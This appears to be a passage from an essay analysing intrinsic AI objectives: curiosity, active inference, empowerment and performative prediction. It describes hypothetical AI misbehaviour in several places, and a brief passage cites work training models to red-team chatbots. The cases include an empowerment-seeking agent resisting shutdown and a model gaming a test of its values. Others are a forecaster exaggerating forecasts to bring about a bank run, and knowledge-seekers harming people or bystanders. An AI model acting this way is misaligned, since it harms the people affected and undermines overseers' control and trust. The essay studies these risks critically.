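- Information gain: the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs when it observes *e*

The Square and Shannon utilities both reward the agent for seeing things it thought unlikely. Wyeth and Hutter describe agents with these utilities as having "an intrinsic desire for surprise". Information gain rewards the agent only if its beliefs become more certain.

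Two coins show the difference. The agent knows that one coin is fair. It knows that the other is biased and lands the same way 90% of the time, but not whether it favours heads or tails. It starts with even odds on the two possibilities, so it gives heads a probability of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The first toss of either coin therefore brings 1 bit of surprise. The agent learns nothing from the fair coin, because it is already certain of that coin's bias. If the biased coin lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it favours heads from 0.5 to 0.9. The entropy of the agent's beliefs falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the agent gains 0.53 bits of information. The table also gives the averages for later tosses.

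| Toss | Surprise (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, every toss | 1 | 0 |
| Biased coin, first toss | 1 | 0.53 |
| Biased coin, second toss | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Biased coin, direction of bias known | 0.47 | 0 |

In every row for the biased coin, surprise exceeds information by 0.47 bits. This excess is noise, which remains no matter how much the agent knows. For the fair coin, all of the surprise is noise.

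A Shannon agent may toss either coin first, but it soon settles on the fair one, which averages 1 bit of surprise per toss, the most any coin can. A Square agent does the same. An information seeker tosses only the biased coin, until it is practically certain of the bias. It can expect to gain at most 1 bit in total, because it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty, whereas a thousand tosses of the fair coin give the Shannon agent a thousand bits of surprise.

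The two measures of surprise can also rank options differently. Suppose machine A always prints one of ten equally likely symbols. Machine B prints a blank half the time and otherwise prints one of a million equally likely symbols. On the Shannon measure, A averages 3.3 bits and B 11, so the agent watches B. On the Square measure, the agent watches A, because A's average of −0.10 is higher than B's −0.25. Shannon utility has no upper limit, so an extremely rare event can outweigh many ordinary ones.

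### The noise trap

*AIXIjs* turns the fair coin example into an experiment called "Hooked on noise". The agents start in a maze, next to a tile that shows a random symbol at every step. There are so many possible symbols that each one is less probable than anything else the agents expect to find. The Square and Shannon agents stop exploring and watch the tile, while the information seeker ignores it and explores the maze normally.

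Orseau accepts the criticism. The 2011 agent worked only in worlds without randomness, and Orseau says in the interview that it might stare at a detuned television forever, which could well be called a kind of self-delusion. The information-gain agent was designed to fix this. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* proves that the agent doesn't treat noise as information. The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do.

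Other experiments in *AIXIjs* compare all three agents in a maze where only the payouts of a reward dispenser are random. The table shows the share of the maze that each agent visited in 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

| Utility | Agent knows the maze but not where the dispenser is | Agent has to learn about each tile separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77% | 99% |
| Square | 66% | 87% |
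| Shannon | 66% | 73% |

In the first column, an agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. Every action then has zero value for the information seeker, so it wanders at random. The surprise seekers stay at the dispenser because its payouts are the only thing they still can't predict. They even collected more reward than an agent designed to seek reward, a result the thesis couldn't explain.

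The Shannon agent's low score in the second column probably has a technical cause. The planning method requires the highest utility the agent could receive, but Shannon utility has no maximum. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* acknowledges that the programmer has to pick a limit arbitrarily, so an agent meant to do without arbitrary rewards still depends on an arbitrary number.

Neural-network agents had the same problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues rewarded agents for encountering things they predicted badly. This worked well in many video games. But when the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to random channels, the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly. This has been known as the "noisy TV" problem ever since.

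More recent work adds curiosity bonuses to the training of language models. Hong and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), trained a model to write prompts that make a chatbot produce toxic text. A novelty bonus stopped it from repeating the few prompts that already worked. In *CDE* (2025), Dai, Song and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a bonus based partly on how low a probability the model assigned to its own answers. In both cases the bonus supplements a reward that people chose for a task, so neither system is goal-neutral.

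### Choosing the questions

Information gain avoids the noise trap, but it depends heavily on the agent's hypotheses. In the maze experiments, the same information-seeking agent explored either 77% or 99% of the same maze, depending on which questions its designer had left open.

This can matter a lot outside a maze. Suppose a designer gives an agent 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about which gene makes a beetle shiny and two about whether a farming method causes animals pain. Answering the beetle question gains the agent about 10 bits of information, and answering the pain question gains it 1. If both studies take equally long, the agent studies beetles first. The designer could reverse this order by listing only two candidate genes and 1,000 degrees of pain. Neither list is wrong, and the agent's calculations are objective in the sense that anyone using the same list would get the same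 numbers.

A designer could avoid writing a list of hypotheses by including every computable one, with a universal prior. But the designer would still have to choose a reference machine, and no computer can do the calculation exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that, for a finite horizon, a program can approach a nearly optimal policy for both surprise seekers and information seekers. However, nobody running the program can tell when its answer is good enough.

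### What none of the measures count

All three utilities depend only on the agent's observations and beliefs, so harm to anyone else doesn't count unless it affects what the agent can learn. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a mushroom is poisonous and starts with even odds. It would gain 0.92 bits on average from a laboratory test that is right 99% of the time, and 1 bit from feeding the mushroom to somebody, which settles the question. An information seeker with only these two options would choose the feeding. If the test were perfect, the two options would be tied, and the agents in *AIXIjs* break ties at random.

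According to Orseau et al., the information seeker avoids inescapable traps, which here means situations in which it can't learn anything more. Avoiding them protects the agent's future research but does nothing for the person who eats the mushroom.

The measures don't count whether the thing being studied survives either. Suppose an agent has 20 bits left to learn about an ant colony. It can watch the ants and gain 0.1 bits per step for 200 steps, or dig up the nest, gain 15 bits at once and lose the other 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching is worth 8.7 bits, so the agent digs. With 0.999, watching is worth 18.1 bits, so it leaves the nest alone. The ants' survival therefore depends on the discount factor, which the designer may have chosen for mathematical convenience.

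Even the patient agent has no reason to keep the colony after those 200 steps. It would build an instrument on the site if it could learn anything by doing so. A designer could prevent this by subtracting a penalty for harm, but would then have to decide what counts as harm and how many bits a colony or a person is worth. Knowledge-seeking agents were supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

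### Musk's case for maximal curiosity

The best-known argument for making AI safe through curiosity comes from Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI in 2023. TechCentral reported in July 2023 that xAI would aim for a "maximally curious" AI instead of explicitly programming morality into it. Musk expected an AI that was just trying to understand the universe to be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He reasoned that humanity is probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*).

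Musk restated the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist, so it would spread intelligence, and that it would want to see how humanity develops. Wiping out humanity would free only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and copies of the same robot aren't interesting. The AI would also lose everything it could have learned from humanity's future. Musk said that these things are "only probabilities", and he doesn't expect humans to control an AI far more intelligent than they are.

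Whether a curious agent would preserve humanity depends on the kind of information it seeks. An information seeker learns almost nothing from its millionth identical robot, so it may well keep humanity if doing so takes few resources. But an agent that seeks surprise would find a television showing static more interesting than a city, because static is less predictable than people.

Musk also compares humanity with rocks and identical robots, which offer little information. Patel asks why the AI wouldn't prefer something it could turn us into. An information seeker would compare us with the most informative use of the same resources. It could keep us and build its laboratories elsewhere if space and materials were plentiful, but if they were scarce, it would keep us only if we were more informative than the best experiment it could run in our place.

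Even an AI that kept us because we were interesting might treat us badly. Shin recalls Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer kills all but five people and tortures the survivors. A curious AI could do harm without being cruel. It would learn more about how a country's towns cope by cutting off the electricity in a random half of them than by watching them. A contented, stable society might also become predictable, which would give the AI a reason to disturb it.

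Patel points out that humans try to understand the universe but don't try to expand the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answers that we could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set up protected zones. Patel asks whether that is the best humans can hope for. Musk replies that Grok, xAI's language model, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." This instruction is an explicit preference about the world, supplied by Grok's developer. If it worked, it would protect us whether or not the AI was curious.

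Patel also doubts that seeking the truth makes anyone good, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had excellent physicists. Musk replies that a scientist stuck inside a system doesn't necessarily believe in it. That may be true of some of them, but one committed Nazi who did good physics would be enough to support the objection, and Patel names Heisenberg as an enthusiastic one. Whether or not that is fair to Heisenberg, a scientist can test theories against experiments without caring about other people.

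### Seeking information without valuing it

Musk's argument also assumes that developers can make an AI that values understanding for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a reason to doubt this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The piece, which doesn't mention Musk, responds to the more general hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would be curious, on the grounds that an AI with no interest in new things would fail to learn what it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a capable AI has to investigate things, but say it can do so by calculating the *value of information*, which is how much better its decisions would be if it knew more.

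Suppose an AI wants only titanium and has time to mine one of two hills. The north hill contains 60 tonnes. The south hill is equally likely to contain 100 tonnes or none. Without more information, the AI mines the north hill, since the south hill averages only 50. If a survey first revealed what was in the south hill, the AI would expect

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 tonnes

The agent would therefore give up as much as 20 tonnes of titanium for the survey. It would survey the south hill as carefully as any geologist, but it would place no value on studying the fossils there, however much there was to learn.

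Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could allow for the benefits of curiosity even if nobody can calculate them. It could notice, for example, how often poking at odd patches of dirt had turned up treasure, and set aside time for it. It could also adjust faster than human instincts, which lead many students to find the mathematics of lightning duller than stories about Thor, although the mathematics is far more useful.

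One example of where this could lead is an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, without making the same cake twice, and then turn all the other galaxies into copies of the best cake. It would look more curious than any human during the search, but afterward it would have no reason to try anything new.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most likely outcome, but not certain. They allow that language models might come to value some kinds of investigation for their own sake, as humans did, though probably not in the same way. They also suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation.

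That suggestion doesn't fit Orseau's agents, whose only utility is knowledge or surprise. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue that an AI devoted to making titanium cubes would refuse to become one that pursued happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an information seeker would refuse any change that made it learn less. Their suggestion is more relevant to systems like Grok, whose developers can't write down a utility function and have to hope that training produces the right one. If training rewards a model for solving problems, the model may investigate only because doing so helps it solve them.

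As long as investigation is useful to its task, a model that values knowledge for its own sake will behave like one that only uses it. A developer could try to tell them apart by offering each a chance to study something irrelevant to its task, such as fossils. But a model that recognised the test might study the fossils just to pass it.

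## Agents that minimise surprise or keep their options open

Some curiosity agents look for things they can't predict. *Active inference*, a theory of behaviour that grew out of neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, instead describes agents that try to make their observations match their expectations. They can do this by changing their expectations or acting on the world. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can stop expecting warmth or put on a coat. The theory tries to do without rewards, so it seems to offer an objective that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of task.

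When it plans, an active inference agent minimises a quantity called *expected free energy*. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) splits this quantity into two terms. With the signs reversed, so that higher is better, the score of a policy is

expected information gain + expected value of log *p̃*(*o*)

The first term is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world by following the policy. The second term is high when the policy leads to observations *o* that have a high probability *p̃*(*o*) under a "prior" over observations.

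### A preference called a prior

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, show the effect of this prior in a small T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives an electric shock, and an agent that enters either arm stays there. The agent can first visit a cue, an arrow that points to the cheese, but it plans only one step ahead.

Suppose the prior gives cheese 70%, a shock 2%, and each of the two possible arrows 14%. With logarithms to base 2, the scores are:

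- enter an arm at random: 0 + ½ log₂ 0.70 + ½ log₂ 0.02 = −3.1
- visit the cue: 1 + log₂ 0.14 = −1.8

The agent visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. If the designer changes the prior to 80% for cheese, 10% for a shock and 5% for each arrow, the scores become −1.8 and −3.3. The agent now enters an arm at random and gets a shock half the time. If the designer instead swaps the figures for cheese and shock in the first prior, the agent uses the cue to find the shock. All three agents have the same correct beliefs about how the maze works.

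The prior over observations, *p̃*, therefore specifies what the agent is to bring about. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that *p̃* usually stays fixed while the agent runs. A forecast would instead give a shock a higher probability after a thousand shocks in a row. Researchers usually write the prior with the same letter *P* as the agent's beliefs, although it rarely matches what the agent's model predicts. It is closer to an ordinary goal than AIXI's dogmatic prior was, because no observation can refute it.

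Designers have to supply this distribution in advance. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, report that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify it. One common solution is to treat the reward from an ordinary reinforcement learning task as the observation the agent prefers. *Scaling active inference* (2019) does this, so its prior includes the reward that the theory was supposed to replace.

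Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of telling an agent to reach the far corner of a nine-square grid. Some agents had a preference for a particular square at each step, and others only had a preference for the destination. In each case, the preference was either concentrated on one square or spread over several. Agents with concentrated step-by-step preferences all succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards. Agents that only had a preference for the destination failed more often but eventually found all six shortest routes, so they might cope better if one were blocked. The form of the preferences therefore affected how much the agents learned, even though they all had the same destination.

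A designer who wanted the agent to have no preferences could give every observation the same probability. The second term would then be the same for every policy, so the agent would seek only information. It would be as indifferent to people's welfare as the curiosity agents were.

### The dark-room objection

If organisms try to avoid surprise, we would expect them to find a dark, quiet room and stay there, but they don't. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

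Friston's reply distinguishes H(*s*), the entropy of the sensory input, from H(*s* | *m*), the average surprise of that input to an agent with model *m*. Suppose an animal expects darkness 1% of the time and eight daylight scenes equally often the rest of the time. In a dark room, the input never varies, so H(*s*) is zero, but the animal's average surprise is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. Outside, where the eight scenes alternate, H(*s*) is 3 bits and the average surprise is about the same. The animal therefore leaves the room. A cave animal that expects darkness 99% of the time would have almost no surprise there and would stay, and Friston points out that such animals exist.

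This answers the objection, but it also means that we can't predict what an agent that minimises surprise will do until somebody specifies its model. Thornton imagines four robots that film football matches, all of which minimise surprise. When a pink blob appears on camera, one robot crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper view. Another does nothing, because its model treats blobs as normal. The third wanders off to a tartan flag, because it expects patterns like that. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston agrees that surprise is "in the eye of the beholder" and says the theory contains a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection: dark-room agents can exist only if they can survive in dark rooms.

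Friston adds that only one model has the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that evolution or a robot designer would select it. Clark objects that somebody still has to specify the robot's job and the period over which to average. Friston answers that the job is simply to keep free energy low over time.

That answer is more plausible for animals than for machines. An animal that shut itself in a cupboard would starve, but a camera robot that expected darkness could sit in one beside a charging socket and encounter almost no surprise for years. Its designer would reject it for not filming any football, but filming football is a goal from outside the theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this criticism more generally, arguing that the account makes little sense without an independent source of goals or desires. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*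 identifies natural selection as one such source for animals, because it supplies innate expectations such as an aversion to dehydration, whereas a machine's designers have to supply its expectations themselves.

### Empowerment and its horizon

Another proposal is to give an agent as much influence over its future as possible, because influence is useful for almost any task. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv called this influence *empowerment*. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's next *n* actions can carry about its later state:

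empowerment = max I(*n* actions; state after *n* steps)

Here I is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that knowing the actions would reveal about the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

In the T-maze, an agent trapped in an arm has 0 bits of empowerment, because every action leads to the same observation. At the start it has 1 bit, because it can choose between the cue and an arm but can't yet tell the two arms apart. After it sees the arrow, its three actions have three different results, so it has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

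These figures depend on what counts as a different result. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so the left and right arms count as different results even before it sees the cue. Wilson and colleagues note that empowerment therefore starts at its maximum, and they built a simpler maze to avoid this. A similar problem would arise outside the maze, where choosing among 16 brands of toothpaste would give 4 bits of empowerment and choosing whether to have an operation would give only 1.

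Changing the number of steps, *n*, can reverse the ranking of two situations. Suppose an adviser wants to maximise a school leaver's empowerment, and each step is a year. A job offers four positions after one year and no others later. A training course leads to two placements after one year and 16 careers after three.

| | *n* = 1 | *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Job | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
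| Course | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | log₂ 16 = 4 bits |

The adviser recommends the job if *n* is 1 and the course if *n* is 3. Both recommendations keep options open, but at different times. Someone who has to support a family this year may well need the earlier options. As with a discount factor, the definition leaves the choice of *n* to the designer.

### Power as an end in itself

An agent may seek power because power helps it to get something else. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that it may also do so for its own sake. They study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Their form of it includes a penalty for the gap between its predicted behaviour and the optimal policy. They show that this gap also appears in a formula for estimating empowerment:

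estimated empowerment = empowerment − gap

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and the estimate reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that power-seeking can be intrinsic as well as instrumental. If two regions offer the same short-term reward, an empowerment-seeking agent prefers the one where it has more control. They warn that even an AI scientist pursuing truth purely out of curiosity could seek power in this way.

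The formula doesn't quite establish this. Closing the gap makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't move the agent into situations where it has more control. Suppose the highest reward is in a room that locks behind the agent and where its actions have no effect. The optimal policy is to go in, and an agent that learned this policy perfectly would have a gap of zero and end up with no empowerment. The penalty is also optional, since setting its weight to zero gives the original Self-AIXI.

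The conclusion is much better supported for an agent designed to maximise its own empowerment. Once switched off, the agent can no longer influence anything, so its empowerment is 0 bits. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no other goal.

### Assistants that empower their users

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about assistants that empower themselves, and train a coding assistant to empower its user instead. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops when the user has a decision to make, so it doesn't need to know what the user wants.

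To create the training examples, the researchers cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how probable the following text was. They kept the longest continuation whose probability was above 2^−η and trained the assistant to suggest it. The value of η determines how much the assistant leaves to the user. They set it to 0.32 in simulations, which requires a probability of at least 80%, and to 4 in a study with people, which requires only about 6%. They chose 4 because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

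Eighteen programmers then compared this assistant with an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The eighteen programmers accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it. This is good evidence that the trained assistant interrupted people less, at least on short programming puzzles.

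It is weaker evidence that the assistant empowered its users. The method measures how hard the user's next words are to predict, which is only an upper limit on how much those words influence the program. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. If most programmers store passwords insecurely, the insecure code is predictable, and the assistant may write it before the user notices there is a decision to make.

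In a study of feedback on Anthropic's assistant Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This suggests that short-term ratings may be a poor guide for training, but also that people may really want to defer to an assistant. A designer who maximises empowerment anyway has decided that users should keep control even when they would prefer to hand it over.

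### Harm to bystanders

Empowering one person can also take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025) tested this in simulated five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walked towards their own goals, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps. Another tried to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither got a reward for helping the bystander.

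The researchers generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities and compared the bystander's empowerment when the assistant was trained with its empowerment when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often it was lower with the trained assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
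| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Maximising empowerment did less harm than inferring goals, especially when the assistant had more abilities. Yang and colleagues suggest a reason for the large difference in the last row. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander moved at random, so that assistant allowed for the bystander's movements. The assistant that inferred goals may have treated the movements as interference and frozen the bystander to stop them.

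In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes harmed the bystander by ending up on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box blocking the exit because the user had no need to go there. Leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment because the assistant is compared with one that moves boxes at random and so sometimes frees the bystander. It wouldn't count if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing, so whoever chooses the comparison decides whether failing to help is a harm.

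Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this objective in 106 layouts where an assistant trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers acknowledge there is no correct answer about whom to favour. A hospital robot that gave everyone equal weight might delay a nurse on the way to an emergency so that a corridor stays clear for a visitor.

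## Predictions that change what they predict

People act on a predictor's forecasts, and what they do can change the outcome, even though the predictor itself can't move boxes or trap bystanders. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A *performative prediction* is one whose publication changes the thing predicted. Forecasts of traffic, crime and share prices can all affect what they describe, unlike a forecast of rain. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), performative predictions are common because so many models make predictions about people.

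### Accurate forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability *q* that a bank will suffer a run, and let *f*(*q*) be the actual probability of a run once readers have seen the figure. The forecast is accurate if *f*(*q*) = *q*, meaning that *q* is a *fixed point* of *f*. If any figure above 50% starts a panic and makes a run 90% likely, while any other figure leaves the probability at 10%, then 10% and 90% are both accurate forecasts.

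Accuracy can't choose between them. Under logarithmic loss, the expected loss at a fixed point *p* is

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

which comes to 0.33 nats at both 10% and 90%. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.) The bank's depositors would not be so indifferent.

If a panic instead makes a run 98% likely, the loss at the higher fixed point drops to 0.10 nats. A predictor that chooses forecasts for their expected score will now announce 98%, and the bank will almost certainly face a run. Nobody gave the predictor a goal concerning banks, but its loss function, which is proper and so rewards only honesty when forecasts have no influence, also rewards making the outcome easier to predict when they do. This gives the predictor an implicit preference for certainty, so it would favour calm if calm were more certain than a run.

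Designers could reverse the predictor's choice and keep the loss proper by adding a penalty of 1 nat whenever a run happens. If the forecast has no influence, the penalty doesn't change which forecast is best, because it doesn't depend on the forecast. For the newspaper, it raises the expected loss to 0.43 for announcing 10% and 1.08 for announcing 98%, so the predictor announces 10%. Any penalty above about 0.26 is enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) recommends scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, because designers then don't have to establish preferences over outcomes. In this example, treating both outcomes alike means setting the penalty to zero, which leads to the run.

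Readers here react only to whether the figure is above 50%, which makes honesty look easier than it is. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a smoother bank run:

*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, but the announcement that scores best under logarithmic loss is about 97%, after which the actual probability of a run is about 94%. Its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.33 at 10% or 90%. The exaggeration makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but it frightens more depositors and so makes the outcome more certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for typical smooth influences, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is completely certain. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

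At least one accurate forecast always exists if *f* has no jumps, but there may be none if it does. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid wave is above 50%, and distancing prevents the wave. A forecast of 50% is the most accurate, but the officials then do nothing and the wave arrives. A forecast of 51% is slightly less accurate, but it leads the officials to act and prevent the wave. Accuracy is a poor guide here because people who ask about a danger usually hope to avert it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about AI forecasts of future risks, which it says should be self-negating prophecies.

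### Where the value judgment lies

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two ways a performative forecast can be good. Let *L*(*q*, *p*) be the expected loss from announcing *q* when the probability of the event is *p*.

- A forecast *q* is *performatively optimal* if it minimises *L*(*q*, *f*(*q*)), which includes the effect of announcing it.
- A forecast *q*\* is *performatively stable* if *q* = *q*\* minimises *L*(*q*, *f*(*q*\*)), so that no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that *q*\* produced.

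Under a strictly proper loss, where only the true probability minimises the expected loss, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

A predictor that searches for the optimal forecast has an incentive to start the run. Its objective contains the value judgment, because whoever decided to score it on outcomes it could influence made predictability count as a benefit, probably without noticing.

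Retraining can also lead to a run even when nothing in the system searches for one. Suppose the newspaper starts with some forecast, observes how often runs follow at similar banks, and makes that frequency its next forecast. In the smooth example, a newspaper that starts at 59% ends up at 10%, and one that starts at 61% ends up at 90%. Near 60%, raising the forecast by one point raises the probability of a run by more than one point, so small differences grow. No step rewards a run, but the starting forecast is a value-laden choice. A developer who trained the first version on records from a banking crisis could have unknowingly set that forecast above 60% and made a run likely.

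Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently well-behaved loss, retraining reaches the same stable point wherever it starts if the forecast's influence is weak enough. When the influence is strong, retraining may never settle. In a case much like the Covid example, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Retraining can also settle on a forecast that is bad even by its own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable points converge to the worst-scoring forecast.

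The newspaper's editors could also list the accurate forecasts and pick one. The value judgment is then theirs, and they may make it well or badly. They could publish 10% to protect depositors, or 98% because they have bet against the bank. Checking the published forecast against events wouldn't reveal their motive, since both forecasts are accurate. For this reason, *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that a self-fulfilling prediction can be faulty even if it is true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape their own data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It then raises the question of whether such predictions are worth having.

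Much of the technical literature doesn't address whether the outcomes that predictions bring about are good. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. A lender's model could meet that standard by recommending interest rates so high that nearly everyone defaults.

### How the incentive can arise unplanned

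Few developers would deliberately reward a predictor for causing bank runs. Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) describes how a company's prediction machine, whose only purpose is to reduce its errors, might still come to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

A small calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a machine predicts each day whether A or B will occur. B always occurs when the machine predicts it, and occurs 1% of the time when the machine predicts A. The machine begins by always predicting A, and after each round of retraining it predicts B as often as B occurred in the round before. B's share of the predictions rises from 0 to 1%, then to about 2%, and reaches 63% after 100 rounds and over 99% after 500. The machine's accuracy rises from 99% to almost 100% because its predictions now make B happen nearly every day, though the training never compared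 the two levels of accuracy. A more capable machine that foresaw this drift might predict B from the start.

*Joint Scoring Rules* describes two other ways this can happen. A model may learn to search, comparing possible forecasts by their expected scores before it gives one. Or developers may improve models by a method other than gradient descent. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, for example, copying the best-scoring predictors favoured those that made their own future easier to predict.

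*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (John Maxwell, 2019) offers a reason for doubt. The machine's model of the world might include a device called Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, without treating that device as special. Such a machine wouldn't choose its answers to influence anything. This would remove deliberate manipulation but not the drift. The machine could also learn that the device's gloomy forecasts usually come true and, on that evidence, issue another.

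All these routes require developers to train a model on events that its own forecasts have influenced, as they ordinarily do with models of traffic, credit or demand.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to remove the incentive by scoring an oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, solely on answers that nobody reads. With a small probability, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before anybody sees the answer. Its reward is

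*R* = *I* × *S*

where *S* is a proper score and *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't. Influencing readers can't increase this reward. Since the oracle doesn't know in advance whether its answer will stay hidden, it does best by always describing what would happen if nobody read it. They call this a *counterfactual oracle*.

One test of the idea used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast stayed hidden, company number *i* earned 26 − *i*. If the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the profit the network predicted. The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not.

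For example, take a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The trained network predicts 6, and if that prediction is public, the company earns

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The only accurate public forecast is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An investor would prefer that figure. A regulator who wants the oracle to disturb the market as little as possible would prefer 6, although publishing 6 would still raise the company's profit by 30%. The design removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate people but not its influence, and someone has to choose which forecast to publish.

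Forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast suits warnings better. In the Covid example, the oracle would predict that a wave is certain, and publishing this would lead officials to prevent the wave. But if a shaky bank had a 55% chance of a run without any forecast, publishing that figure would start the panic.

Hiding answers can also put people at risk. If the mechanism hides one storm warning in 100, the people in that storm's path get no warning. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by hiding answers only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Designers also have to control what happens after a real answer is hidden. If officials would respond by asking a second oracle, the first would predict a world influenced by the second one's answer. And if the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to give patients the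 treatment even though nobody has seen the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting an oracle to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. They warn against using such an oracle where naming an unlikely possibility can make it likely. For example, if it were asked whether a bank run was coming, answering "yes" would be enough to start one.

### Scoring rules that keep forecasts nearly honest

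Designers could instead keep scoring public forecasts and look for a better scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a question has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, some proper scoring rule makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the designer likes. No rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes.

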